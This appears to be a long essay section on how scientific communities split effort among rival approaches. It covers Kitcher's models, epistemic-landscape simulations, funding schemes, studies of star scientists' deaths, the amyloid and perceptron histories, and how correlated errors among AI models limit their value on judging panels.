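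| People on A and B | At most one approach is workable | Unrelated | B is workable only if A is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 58.3% | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| 9 and 1 | 66.6% | 61.4% | 57.9% |
| 8 and 2 | 71.8% | 63.2% | 57.4% |
| 7 and 3 | 74.8% | 63.9% | 56.7% |
| 6 and 4 | 75.7% | 63.7% | 55.6% |
| 5 and 5 | 74.9% | 62.4% | 54.1% |

If the approaches are unrelated, the best split is seven and three. Kitcher assumed, to keep the algebra simple, that the two methods never both succeed, which makes hedging more valuable. At the best split, one more person would add equally much to either approach. If the chance of success is *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)), where *k* measures how fast an approach responds to extra people, this gives:

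best number on A = (*kN* + ln *p*_A − ln *p*_B) / 2*k*

Here *N* is 10 and *k* is 0.357, so the answer is 5.97, or six and four.

In the last column, the approaches fail together. Both might rest on an assumption that has a 60 percent chance of being true. If it is true, A is workable and B has a 50 percent chance of being workable. If it is false, neither is workable. Everyone should then work on A, because B never works when A doesn't. Two laboratories with different methods may therefore provide no hedge if both methods depend on the same untested assumption.

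A manager who doesn't know whether the approaches are unrelated should still usually split the group. Compared with putting everyone on A, a seven-three split gains 5.6 points if the approaches are unrelated and loses 1.6 points if B depends on A. Putting everyone on A is therefore better only if she is more than about 78 percent sure of the dependence. The exact split matters less than having one. If the approaches are unrelated, putting anywhere from one to six people on B is better than putting none.

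All this assumes that each extra person adds less than the one before. Nunn, Horner and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities*, give one reason why that might be true. In their model, researchers either make discoveries or catch up on other people's, and larger communities have more to catch up on. Even with perfect information, the rate of progress grows only with the square root of the community's size, so half the people would make about 71 percent as much progress as all of them.

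Some approaches produce nothing until enough researchers work on them, so splitting a small community may create two teams that are too small. Kitcher shows that if the whole community is barely enough to realize one approach's potential, everyone should work on the better approach.

For theories he derives a separate condition, in which the community gains *u*₁ if everyone works on the true theory and loses *u*₁ if everyone works on the false one. If it splits and one theory overcomes its problems while the other doesn't, it gains a smaller amount, *u*₂. Let *q*₁ and *q*₂ be the probabilities that each theory is true, and *p* the chance that a true theory overcomes its problems. Splitting is better when:

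*p* × *u*₂ > (*q*₁ − *q*₂) × *u*₁

Suppose *u*₁ is 100, *u*₂ is 60 and *p* is one half. At odds of 51 to 49, the left side is 30 and the right side is 2, so the community should split. At 80 to 20, the right side is 60, so the community shouldn't split.

### Splitting up without a planner

Most scientists choose their own topics. Kitcher suggested that ambition could spread them over rival approaches. Suppose whoever solves the problem wins a prize, and everyone working on a successful approach is equally likely to win it. If all ten researchers work on A, each has a 5.8 percent chance of the prize, and the first to switch to B would have a 9 percent chance. A second would also gain by switching, since her chance would rise from 6.4 to 7.7 percent. A third would not, since her chance would fall from 7.1 to 6.6 percent. The group ends up with eight researchers on A and two on B, and it succeeds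 63.2 percent of the time, close to the best possible.

In science, usually only the first to succeed gets the prize. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, argues that this rule is a sensible way to allocate researchers, especially when a second success adds little to the first. A strict version of the rule leads to less hedging in the ten-researcher example. Suppose a coin toss decides which approach was first when both succeed. The second person to leave A would then have a 5.5 percent chance of the prize instead of 6.1, so she stays. Only one person works on B, and the group succeeds 61.4 percent of the time.

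Credit draws too many researchers to the favored approach because a newcomer shares in successes that would have happened without her. The tenth person on A adds 0.7 percentage points to the group's chance of success but gets a 5.8 percent chance of the prize. In a large community, this crowding may do no harm. With 100 researchers, Kitcher's prize would lead 67 to work on A and 33 on B. The best split is 52 and 48, but the community would succeed 72 percent of the time either way.

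Ambition does a poor job of spreading researchers when an approach needs a critical mass. Suppose that 100 researchers all work on approach A, and that A and its rival B each need 30 people to reach their full potential and gain little from the first few. On one of Kitcher's curves, a researcher who switched to B alone would have a 0.1 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with 0.6 percent if she stayed. If eight people switched together, each would have a 0.66 percent chance, and others would then have reason to follow. Kitcher concluded that laboratory directors who can move a whole team at once make a community more flexible.

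Ambitious researchers also have to judge the neglected approach correctly. If all ten think B has a 15 percent chance of being workable, nobody will leave A. This is true even if 15 percent is correct, when the best split would be eight on A and two on B. In *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), Strevens examined several ways too many scientists could end up in one program. Crowding deters some scientists, but a shared bias toward a certain kind of research will still draw more people to it than its merits justify.

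Stubbornness, which kept alternatives from being abandoned in Zollman's model, could also divide researchers between A and B. Kitcher says it was no bad thing for chemistry that Joseph Priestley gave the phlogiston theory every chance. But the number of stubborn people depends on temperament and history, not on B's prospects. If seven of the ten refused to leave B, the group would succeed only 56 percent of the time, less often than if everyone worked on A. Ambitious people at least have a reason to leave B when its prospects fall.

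### Followers and mavericks

Most research is more complicated than choosing between two known methods, because there are many possible approaches and nobody knows in advance which are good. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) modeled this as a search across a map of 101 by 101 squares. Each square represents an approach, a combination of a question, instruments, methods and background theories. Its height represents the importance of what a scientist would learn by using that approach. Most of the map is flat and worthless, but it has two hills.

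Scientists start on the flat ground and can see only neighboring squares. Weisberg and Muldoon compared three kinds:

- Controls climb when they can and ignore everyone else.
- Followers prefer squares that others have visited and found valuable.
- Mavericks prefer squares nobody has visited.

Ten mavericks found both peaks in 99 percent of the simulations, taking 80 rounds on average, while ten followers never found both. Four hundred mavericks explored 90 percent of the two hills within 200 rounds, while 400 followers got stuck after exploring 17 percent. Adding ten mavericks to the 400 followers raised that figure to 28 percent. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that mavericks stimulate followers, and that the best community probably has many followers and a few mavericks.

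Their program had mistakes. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, inspected the code and found that followers moved to visited squares at least as good as their own, when they should have moved only to better ones. On flat ground, where every square is equally good, a follower would step onto a new square, step back to the one it had just left, and repeat this forever. Because of a different mistake, the controls stood still 98 percent of the time on flat ground.

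Once the followers' rule was corrected, mavericks no longer helped the followers. A hundred followers explored 23 percent of the hills on their own and 21 percent when 50 mavericks were present. The mixed group did better only because of what the mavericks themselves found. Alexander and colleagues also distinguished between scientists working on different projects and scientists choosing projects in different ways, which the original paper had conflated. A community of only mavericks spreads out very well, even though all its members choose in the same way.

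Thoma (2014), in *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited*, noticed that all-maverick groups beat every mixture even in the original results. Weisberg and Muldoon's case for followers rested on the assumption that followers cost less, which wasn't in the model. Thoma also thought the followers were unrealistic because they spent much of their time repeating work whose results were already available. As a contrast, she gave the economist John Hicks, who followed John Maynard Keynes without repeating his work.

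In Thoma's version, nobody repeats work on purpose. "Explorers" look for unvisited squares far from other people's work, and "extractors" look for unvisited squares close to the best work so far. Thoma also varied how far scientists could see and move. When they could reach only neighboring squares, groups made up entirely of explorers did better early on. After 50 rounds, forty explorers had found 15 percent of the total value on the map, compared with 8 percent for an even mixture. When scientists could reach three squares or more, mixtures did best. With a range of ten squares, the mixtures' results also varied less. After 150 rounds, the standard deviation was 3.1 percentage points for groups with 40 percent explorers, compared with 12.5 for all-extractor groups.

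Thoma's explanation is that extractors can build on a discovery only if they hear about it and can switch to it. But scientists who could reach the whole map made slower progress than those with a range of ten, apparently because the extractors all rushed to the higher hill and neglected the lower one. Wu (2023), in *Those Who Know Better*, found a related effect on landscapes with many peaks. Groups learned better when members switched to a solution chosen at random from those that beat their own than when they always took the best one available.

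At a range of ten, extractors found more than four times as much per round as explorers, so a scientist who cares only about her own output has no reason to explore. Thoma suggests that fame and grants for novel work may make up the difference. Her model is a better argument for mixed communities than the original, but the best mixture depends on how far people can see and how many hills there are. No research manager knows either of these. Alexander and colleagues are also skeptical, concluding that learning from others helps only on some landscapes.

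### Whether diversity trumps ability

In 2004, Hong and Page published a theorem, often summarized as "diversity trumps ability", based on their model of people who take turns improving a solution. Under the theorem's assumptions, a large enough team picked at random from a large enough pool outperforms an equally large team of the best individuals.

For example, suppose solutions have whole-number values from 1 to 4. A "starter" can improve a 1 or a 2 to a 3 but cannot improve a 3. A "finisher" can improve a 3 to a 4 but cannot improve a 1 or a 2. If each starting point is equally likely, a starter working alone ends with an average of 3.25 and a finisher with 2.75. Starters are the better individuals, but two of them together still average 3.25 because both get stuck at 3. A starter and a finisher together always reach 4. If the pool is half starters and half finishers, two people picked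 at random average 3.5, more than the two best individuals do.

The proof uses the same idea. In a huge pool, the top performers are all copies of the single best type of solver. A large random team almost certainly includes every type. By the assumption that Romaniega criticized, each imperfect solution has at least one type that can improve it, so a team with every type never gets stuck.

In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson (not the Thompson who worked on the landscape model) argued that the theorem was false as stated, that the repaired version was trivial, and that it gave no support to claims about real teams. The example supports her last point. If only one person in ten is a starter, random pairs average 2.98 and do worse than two starters. A random team would need at least five members to do better. The theorem guarantees an advantage at some team size, but that size may be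 far larger than is practical. It also gives no reason to think that people with different backgrounds will get stuck in different places.

In the example, a manager who knew where each person gets stuck would do better than random selection by picking one starter and one finisher. That is a good reason to look at what a candidate can do that the rest of the team can't, and it doesn't require ignoring ability.

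### What a funder can do

A funder can set the split directly by reserving part of its budget for less popular approaches. In the ten-researcher example, if the approaches are unrelated, reserving anything from 10 to 60 percent of the places for B is better than reserving none, so a funder can help even if it misjudges B's prospects quite badly.

Some agencies already divide their money in advance, but by field rather than by approach. According to Ottaviani's slides *Resource Allocation across Fields* (2019), the US National Science Foundation sets each field's budget beforehand, while the European Research Council divides its money in proportion to the applications each field submits. A funder that applied the European Research Council's rule to rival approaches would send more money to those that were already crowded.

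There is little evidence that such steps change what scientists do. Weisberg (2013), in *Modeling herding behavior and its risks*, found in simulations that rewards for risky research had a small but significant effect on a community's progress. Strevens mentions that the National Science Foundation runs programs to draw scientists into neglected areas, but thinks it has very little power over where they work. How the money is given probably matters too. *Scientific Grant Funding* (2022), an overview of the research on grants, argues that grants are likely to support early, exploratory work better than patents, prizes or procurement contracts do. That fits the example, since a grant pays the people working on B even if B fails.

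Wu and O'Connor (2022) suggest in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that funders who hold a lottery after a first screening weight it, so that favored approaches have a better chance and others still have some. If a lottery assigned each of the ten researchers to A with probability 0.7 and to B otherwise, the group would succeed 62.8 percent of the time on average. A fair coin would give 60.9 percent, still better than putting everyone on A.

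These figures come from a model, and Wu and O'Connor argue for lotteries without comparing what lotteries and ordinary panels have funded. They think lotteries are most useful where accuracy matters more than speed. They also note other researchers' warning that the screening before a lottery can preserve existing funding gaps between Black and white applicants. A lottery can choose only among submitted proposals, so it can't fund work on B if eminent scientists have discouraged everyone from pursuing it.

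Having several independent funders can help keep rival approaches alive if their judgments differ. Suppose three funders each back whichever of two approaches, A or B, they think is better, and each independently chooses A 70 percent of the time. Both approaches then get money 63 percent of the time, whereas a single funder who picks one approach never supports both. If the three rely on the same advisers, they may all make the same choice and leave the other approach without money.

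But funders who judge independently and well may all pick A, because A is the better bet. They would then repeat the mistake of Kitcher's chemists with more money. Wu and O'Connor recommend that when one funder concentrates on a topic, others fund different ones, which requires each to know what the rest are supporting. That is difficult when much of the money is private. Wu and O'Connor report that businesses fund 72 percent of American research and development. Grantmakers can at least judge each approach independently, then compare their planned grants before spending and move some money to approaches nobody has chosen.

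## Keeping dominant scientists from closing off rival research

Researchers may avoid an unpopular approach if pursuing it means challenging the most famous person in their field. The physicist Max Planck wrote in 1948 that a new scientific truth gains acceptance because its opponents eventually die, not because they change their minds. If he was right, a field should change after it loses an eminent scientist.

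### What happens when a star scientist dies

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested this in the life sciences. They listed 12,935 elite researchers, chosen for funding, citations, patents, prizes or membership of a national academy. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61.

They defined each star's subfields by starting with every paper from the five years before the star's death that listed the star as last author, the usual place for the head of a laboratory. An algorithm in PubMed, a database of medical research, then found other papers on the same subject by comparing titles, abstracts and the keywords that professional indexers assign. It ignored citations and coauthorship, so a subfield could include people who had never worked with the star. For one 1998 paper from the laboratory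 of Ira Herskowitz, a yeast biologist who died in 2003, it found 72 related papers. The 452 stars had 3,076 subfields, most very narrow.

Subfields grow and shrink even when no star dies, so Azoulay and colleagues compared the dead stars' subfields with 31,142 subfields of stars who were still alive. Each control subfield started from a living star's paper that appeared in the same journal and year as the dead star's paper and had a similar number of authors and citations. The two stars' ages were within five years of each other. Before the deaths, the two sets of subfields had almost the same number of papers and followed similar trends. The researchers measured the effect of a death as the change in the dead star's subfields minus the change in the controls.

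After a star scientist died, papers by the star's past coauthors fell by 20.7 percent, and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent. Coauthors had written only about a ninth of the papers, so the total rose by about 5 percent, though this could be due to chance. These counts exclude the star's own papers, which also stopped.

The 8.6 percent figure for outsiders is an average difference over the years after the death, though Undark's *Do the Deaths of Top Scientists Make Way for New Growth?* describes it as a yearly growth rate. The margin of error runs from about 3 to 15 percent. The figure for coauthors is less settled. In an early version of the study, reported by PBS, their output fell by about 40 percent, while outsiders' output rose by 8 percent, close to the final figure.

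The extra papers were mostly ones that other scientists went on to cite heavily:

| How often others cited the paper, compared with all papers from its year | Change in papers by non-collaborators |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1 percent | +38% |

Most of the growth came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, though they weren't necessarily new to science. They worked on the subfield's central questions. The growth was confined to papers that cited nothing from within the subfield, so the newcomers were bringing in ideas from elsewhere. They also tended to cite more recent work, and the number of papers that didn't cite the star grew about twice as much as the number that did.

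### Why outsiders stayed away

Too few of the stars were in a position to reject rivals' papers and grant applications for this to explain the pattern. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that review grants for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, and only three others edited journals.

Azoulay and colleagues concluded that a star's presence was enough to discourage outsiders. Papers by non-collaborators rose by 13 percent after the more highly cited half of the stars died, and by 4 percent after the others died. When they split the stars by funding instead, the figures were 18 and 1 percent. The physicist Aaron Clauset told Undark that superstars don't have to exert power to be powerful, because many other people have a stake in their ideas.

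Those other people may go on discouraging outsiders after the star has died. Among the more highly cited stars, outsiders entered less when the star left behind a close circle or well-placed allies:

| Feature of the subfield before the death | Growth where it was weak | Growth where it was strong |
|---|---|---|
| Papers closely resemble one another | +22% | +7% |
| Authors mostly work within one circle | +14% | +7% |
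| Star's coauthors sit on grant panels | +14% | −8% |
| Star's coauthors hold much of the funding | +19% | +9% |

This evidence is weaker than the main result. Several of the differences could be due to chance, and subfields with tight circles may differ from others in unrelated ways. Deterrence is also an inference, since nobody asked the newcomers why they entered the field. Some may not have known that the star had died, and editors who received fewer papers from the star's group may have had more room for others.

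### What the deaths leave open

The study doesn't show that the subfields became more accurate. Citations measure attention, and scientists may cite a paper because it is fashionable or easy to build on. The study also doesn't show that the newcomers proved the star wrong. Azoulay and colleagues found no sign that the new papers made earlier work obsolete, and they compare the new papers to a series of small revolutions.

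Science as a whole may not have gained either. The newcomers published no more papers in total than before, so their work in the star's subfields replaced work they would have done elsewhere. Science gained only if the new work was more valuable than the work it replaced.

Most of the effect came from stars who died relatively young, although people often read the study as about old scientists. In subfields whose stars died at an advanced age, the effect was small and uncertain. Azoulay and colleagues also mention several earlier studies that found little evidence that established scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary ideas.

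On the blog ProMarket, Azoulay and Graff Zivin wrote that stars tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long". The published article more cautiously calls the implications for society ambiguous and declines to draw policy conclusions, which fits the evidence better. It also warns against applying the results to fields organized differently, such as mathematics, where people often work alone, or particle physics, where everyone needs the same expensive machines.

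### What stars contribute

Earlier research by the same group had found that coauthors publish less after a star's death, especially if they worked on similar topics. This drop is a measure of what a field loses. It suggests that stars do more than crowd out other researchers, since otherwise their closest colleagues should have done better without them.

Leaders also set common standards and methods, which lets people build on one another's results. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that this may be most valuable when a field is new. A young subject that changes its basic assumptions every year may never collect enough evidence to test any of them. The chance to lead a field also encourages people to take risks early in their careers. In Lab Manager's *New Science Blooms after Star Researchers Die, Study Finds*, Azoulay said that people do extraordinary things in the hope of becoming leaders,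 but that once they lead they may dismiss foreign ideas "too quickly and for too long".

Leaders also spend much of their time turning down bad ideas. People rarely notice when a rejection saves a field from wasting ten years of funding, so complaints about gatekeepers come mainly from people whose proposals failed, including some whose proposals were bad.

### Many papers from the same few people

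*Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2019) provides a better test of accuracy. It compares 51,292 published claims that a particular drug raises or lowers the activity of a particular gene with results from a large program of automated experiments. The program had measured the effects of thousands of compounds without regard to what anyone had published. A claim counted as replicated if the experiments found a change in the same direction. Of the published claims, 56 percent replicated, compared with about half expected from random matching.

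One study examined 2,493 claims that more than one paper supported and on which automated experiments gave a consistent answer. The community studying a claim was considered centralized if a few investigators wrote most of the papers about it. The odds of replication in the most centralized communities were 0.36 times those in the least centralized. If a claim from one of the least centralized communities had an 80 percent chance of replicating, a claim from one of the most centralized would have a 59 percent chance.

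Among claims with many supporting papers, those from decentralized communities were about 45 percent more likely to replicate. A claim with wide support from a centralized community was about as likely to replicate as one that appeared in a single paper. This is what we would expect from the effective number of judgments, since ten papers from one group may share the same mistake. Pairs of papers that shared an author agreed about the direction of an effect 98.9 percent of the time, compared with 88.9 percent for pairs that did not.

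The study found an association, so centralization may not be the cause. A few people may dominate a topic because others have tried it, found nothing and moved on. Matching the direction of an effect is also a modest standard for replication. Some of the study's evidence supports gatekeepers, since claims in prominent journals replicated more often. Danchev and colleagues also accept that teams who work together repeatedly are more productive, so breaking them up would sacrifice some productivity.

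The automated experiments were useful because they came from outside the field. A field can't get the same information by checking its own results. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) argues that when researchers share methods, data and assumptions, their replications are more likely to succeed whether or not the finding would hold elsewhere.

### When papers dominate instead of people

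A field can also settle on old ideas without a powerful person causing it. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1 percent of papers received 8.6 percent of citations when the field published 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7 percent when it published 100,000. The share of citations going to the least-cited half fell from 43.7 percent to slightly above 20 percent.

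The list of most-cited papers also changes less from year to year in large fields. Across all subjects, the correlation between consecutive years' rankings of the fifty most-cited papers is about 0.25 in a field that publishes 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in one that publishes 100,000. Chu and Evans suggest that readers with too much to read rely on well-known papers, and that authors cite those papers to show where their own work belongs. New ideas also compete for attention, so few get enough to spread gradually.

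Chu and Evans say in their supplementary information that they can't rule out a more favorable explanation, in which small fields may try various approaches until they find a fruitful one, which then attracts more researchers. A stable list of leading papers would then be a result of success. *The Gerontocratization of Science* (2024) found that new papers now collect more citations in their first two years than they used to, and that fewer go uncited. A high concentration of citations is therefore a poor guide to whether a field has closed itself off.

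In May 2026 Evans and other colleagues published a study in *Science* on aging researchers. According to *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (Steimer, 2026), the study covered 12.5 million scholars and found that the work a scientist cites gets about a month older with each year of her career. Younger scientists more often wrote "disruptive" papers, and older ones more often combined existing ideas in new ways. The study also linked the end of mandatory retirement for American professors in 1994 to faster aging in American science.

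Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, reject both the measure and the conclusion about retirement. The index sorts later papers into those that cite a paper but none of its references (*A*), those that cite both (*B*) and those that cite only the references (*C*):

disruption = (*A* − *B*) / (*A* + *B* + *C*)

A paper with only three citations gets a disruption score of 0.33 if two of the citing papers cite none of its references and the third cites at least one. In the study's data, the most disruptive countries are Iraq and Nigeria, where more than 55 percent of papers have a positive score, compared with 27 percent in China. Larrègue and Gingras also found that references had been getting older in both the United States and Britain since well before 1994, with no visible break that year. France and Germany still have mandatory retirement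 for professors, and neither scores higher than the United States.

Their criticism is convincing, and it weakens two findings that seemed to point in opposite directions. Chu and Evans used a disruption index to show that large fields produce fewer disruptive papers, and Azoulay and colleagues used one to show that the newcomers weren't especially disruptive. The other results in both papers don't depend on a disruption index.

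Even if older scientists write less disruptive papers, aging may not be the reason. In Asia Business Daily's *Why Do Older Scientists Become More Conservative?*, the biomedical engineer Park Jonghwa points out that the most disruptive people may leave academia early. *The Longevity of Innovation* (2026) found that some scientists remain innovative throughout their careers, though they publish fewer papers and are becoming rarer.

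### The amyloid hypothesis

Critics of Alzheimer's research often say that a dominant group closed off the field. In 1992, John Hardy and Gerald Higgins set out the amyloid hypothesis, which holds that the disease begins when protein fragments called beta-amyloid build up in the brain, and that other damage follows, including tangles of a second protein, tau.

The hypothesis was a reasonable favorite because no rival theory had genetic evidence as strong. Some families carry mutations that increase production of beta-amyloid or change its form, and their members develop Alzheimer's unusually young. People with Down syndrome have an extra copy of the gene for the protein that beta-amyloid comes from, and they often develop the disease early. In 2012 researchers in Iceland reported a mutation that reduces production of beta-amyloid and protects against the disease.

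The evidence of suppression is mostly testimony. In 2019 the journalist Sharon Begley reported in the medical news outlet STAT on more than two dozen interviews with scientists who had pursued alternatives to the amyloid hypothesis. They said its supporters had influenced which papers top journals accepted, who received grants and tenure, and who spoke at conferences. So many similar accounts deserve to be taken seriously. But reviewers reject most grant applications in any field, and a rejected scientist usually can't tell prejudice from a fair judgment that her proposal was weak. Telling them apart would require comparing how reviewers treat equally good proposals for and against the hypothesis, and interviews can't provide that comparison.

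The poor results of amyloid drugs are a stronger reason to think the field was too concentrated. A 2008 study followed up patients who had received an experimental vaccine against beta-amyloid. Some had almost no plaques left in their brains when they died but had still developed severe dementia. Several large trials of other amyloid drugs then failed. Supporters replied that the patients had received treatment too late, which was plausible but made the hypothesis harder to refute. Most of these trials relied on the same assumption, so the money could have been better spent on another approach, even one with a much lower chance of working.

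A later trial of the drug lecanemab gave the hypothesis some support. Among 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's, those who took the drug declined by 1.21 points in 18 months on an 18-point scale, compared with 1.66 points for those who took a placebo. That is 27 percent less decline, but a difference of 0.45 points is small, and about one in eight patients who took the drug had swelling in the brain. Beta-amyloid therefore probably contributes to the disease, but removing it has so far helped only a little.

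Rival approaches haven't done better. Several antibodies against tau failed in trials. Supporters of the theory that viruses contribute to Alzheimer's were among those who had complained of exclusion, but in 2025 researchers reported that the antiviral drug valacyclovir had not slowed the disease in 120 patients who had been infected with herpes. Large trials of the diabetes drug semaglutide failed the same year. These failures make it hard to argue that the field would have a cure by now if its leaders had been more open. They don't show that reviewers were right to reject earlier proposals, because approaches with less funding reach trials with less preparation.

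In 2022 an investigation in *Science* found signs of manipulated images in an influential 2006 paper on one form of beta-amyloid, which its authors retracted in 2024. The paper misled other researchers. But the hypothesis was already fourteen years old when the paper appeared, and the genetic evidence doesn't depend on it, which weakens the claim people sometimes make that fraud is to blame for the field's direction.

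### Minsky and Papert on perceptrons

In the late 1950s, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early neural network, a machine that learns from examples by adjusting the strength of its connections. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two leading researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published *Perceptrons*, a book of theorems about what such machines can't do. In the usual story, the book stopped research on neural networks for more than a decade.

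The mathematics was correct. A simple perceptron with two inputs, each 0 or 1, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and answers "yes" if the total is above a threshold. Suppose it should answer "yes" when exactly one input is 1. Each weight must then be above the threshold by itself. The threshold can't be negative, because the answer has to be "no" when both inputs are 0. But then the sum of the two weights is also above the threshold, so the perceptron wrongly answers "yes" when both inputs are 1. The book proved that larger perceptrons have similar difficulties.

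Researchers already knew that a network with a middle layer can solve this problem. One unit detects whether at least one input is 1, another detects whether both are, and the output combines the two. But researchers had no widely known way to train such networks. Minsky and Papert wrote that their "intuitive judgment" was that extending perceptrons to several layers would be "sterile". This guess turned out to be wrong, though they also called the question important for research.

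In 1988 Papert admitted that there had been "some hostility" behind the research, and that he and Minsky had thought neural networks were taking money and effort that belonged elsewhere. They also had institutional influence, because their center was one of the few that received most of the US Defense Department research agency's money for artificial intelligence. These centers favored programs built from explicit rules and symbols.

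The timing counts against the usual story, however. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran, who interviewed many of those involved, found that several groups had given up on neural networks before the book appeared, because they couldn't train more than one layer. The book then gave others a respectable reason to stay away. In the peptic ulcer case, too, people blamed a famous publication for a decision that most of the field had already made.

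Some researchers kept working on neural networks, especially outside the United States. In 1967, Shun'ichi Amari in Japan had described a way to train networks with several layers, and Teuvo Kohonen in Finland and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan continued their research in the 1970s. Paul Werbos described the training method now called backpropagation in his 1974 Harvard dissertation, but it attracted wide attention only after David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a version of it in 1986. If the field had had more money and respect, people might well have noticed the method several years sooner.

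Neural networks could hardly have succeeded forty years sooner without Minsky and Papert's influence, because the 2012 breakthrough that convinced most of the field relied on fast graphics processors and more than a million labeled photographs, neither of which existed in 1969. Their influence probably delayed research on training methods by some years, and the lack of computing power explains most of the remaining delay. Prominent scientists can also help an unpopular approach by defending it. Neural networks lost their best-known defender when Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971, at a time when his support would have mattered most.

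### Signs of harmful dominance

Fame, age and a large share of citations say little about whether a leader is doing harm, because good leaders have them too. The following signs are more informative:

- Researchers describe a rival approach as promising in private but don't propose it, or tell students that it would ruin their careers.
- Reviewers reject rival proposals for contradicting the favored theory and can't name a fault in the method.
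- Most of the papers that support the main claims share authors, methods or data.
- Supporters explain each failed prediction after the event, and nobody will say beforehand what result would change their mind.
- The leader's former students and coauthors control most of the funding and review one another's work.
- The field's ideas circulate within a narrow group. *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse* (2023) treats this as a warning that interest in them may later collapse.

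None of these signs proves much alone. A small new field will show several of them because it has few members. The case is stronger if outsiders who test the main claims get worse results than insiders do, as Danchev and colleagues found. Measuring a leader's influence weight also helps, but it shows only how much power she has, not whether she deserves it.

### What people have tried

Hiding authors' names is one of the few remedies with good experimental evidence. In 2022 a team led by the economist Jürgen Huber sent reviewers a finance paper that a Nobel laureate had written with a little-known colleague. When reviewers saw only the laureate's name, 23 percent recommended rejection, compared with 48 percent when they saw no name and 65 percent when they saw only the colleague's. Anonymity would reduce this advantage, although reviewers in a small field can often guess who wrote a paper.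 It also wouldn't help someone whose idea reviewers would dislike no matter who proposed it.

Limiting how much grant money one scientist can hold has proved difficult. In 2017 the NIH proposed capping each scientist's funding at the equivalent of about three large grants, but it dropped the plan within weeks after many researchers objected, and set aside money for younger scientists instead. Undark reports that the average age at which researchers receive their first big NIH grant rose from about 36 in 1980 to 42 in 2016, and that younger scientists received less money partly because they applied less often. If discouragement is part of why they applied less, a larger budget will help only if younger scientists believe they have a chance of getting a grant.

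Little evidence supports forced retirement. The 1994 change had no clear effect, and the deaths of older star scientists hardly changed their subfields.

Open data makes it easier for outsiders to check a leader's results without her permission. The physicist Sergey Frolov's laboratory saves and shares all its data, and in a paper in *Science* he and his collaborators urge everyone in condensed matter physics to do the same (Pittwire, 2026). Critics still need time and money to examine the data, so a funder may have to pay for that work as well.

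Rival camps can also agree on a test before anyone runs it. Supporters of two leading theories of consciousness did this for a study published in *Nature* in 2025. Neutral teams collected brain recordings from 256 people, and the results contradicted important predictions of both theories. Neither camp abandoned its theory, but outsiders now have a record of what each side predicted, which makes it harder for either camp to explain the failures away.

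If outsiders stay away mainly because a star scientist's presence discourages them, removing her from committees won't change much. Inviting outsiders in may do more good. A laboratory head could ask a newcomer to spend three months trying to show that the main project won't work, have someone else judge the result, and promise in writing that the newcomer's next contract won't depend on it. Nobody has tested this as carefully as Azoulay and colleagues studied the deaths of star scientists, but it is inexpensive and doesn't require the laboratory to lose its star.

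## Adding AI models to a group of judges or researchers

A group that wants an outside opinion can also ask an AI model. Asking a second model costs very little more, so a manager needs to know how much the second one adds.

Suppose five human experts make equally accurate estimates with unrelated errors. Some AI models are as accurate as the experts, and their errors are unrelated to the experts' errors. But the models' errors have a correlation of 0.6 with one another, about what researchers have measured for rough numerical estimates. The table gives the panel's effective number of judgments:

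| AI models added to five experts | Each model counts as one member | The models' average counts as one member |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 6.3 |

The first model improves the panel's accuracy as much as another expert would. The second adds nothing if its answer counts as much as an expert's, because it gives more weight to the errors that models share. With five models counted this way, the panel is less accurate than the experts alone. A manager using several models should therefore average their answers first and count the result as one opinion. She should also collect the experts' estimates before they consult a model, or their errors will start to resemble the model's.

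### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Two accurate models often agree simply because both are right, so the researchers measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, this happened 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if the models had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

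Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. On Hugging Face, sharing a basic design added another 8 points. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13 points more often than two models of average accuracy.

The study doesn't establish why the models make the same mistakes. Developers train their models on much of the same text, and models with the same design may have started as the same partly trained model. Accurate models may agree more because the questions they still miss tend to have one very tempting wrong answer. Some of their shared "mistakes" may also be correct answers that the answer key marks as wrong.

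A second model can help find mistakes even if its vote adds little. Suppose two models are each right on 85 percent of questions with four options. If their errors were unrelated and their wrong answers random, someone who checked every disagreement would find 95 percent of the first model's mistakes. Suppose instead that their errors have a correlation of 0.39, the average Kohli measured, and that they choose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time when both are wrong. They would then disagree on 18 percent of questions, and someone who checked those would find 71 percent of the first model's mistakes. The other 29 percent are harder to notice because both models give the same answer.

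Shared mistakes also distort the results when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct.

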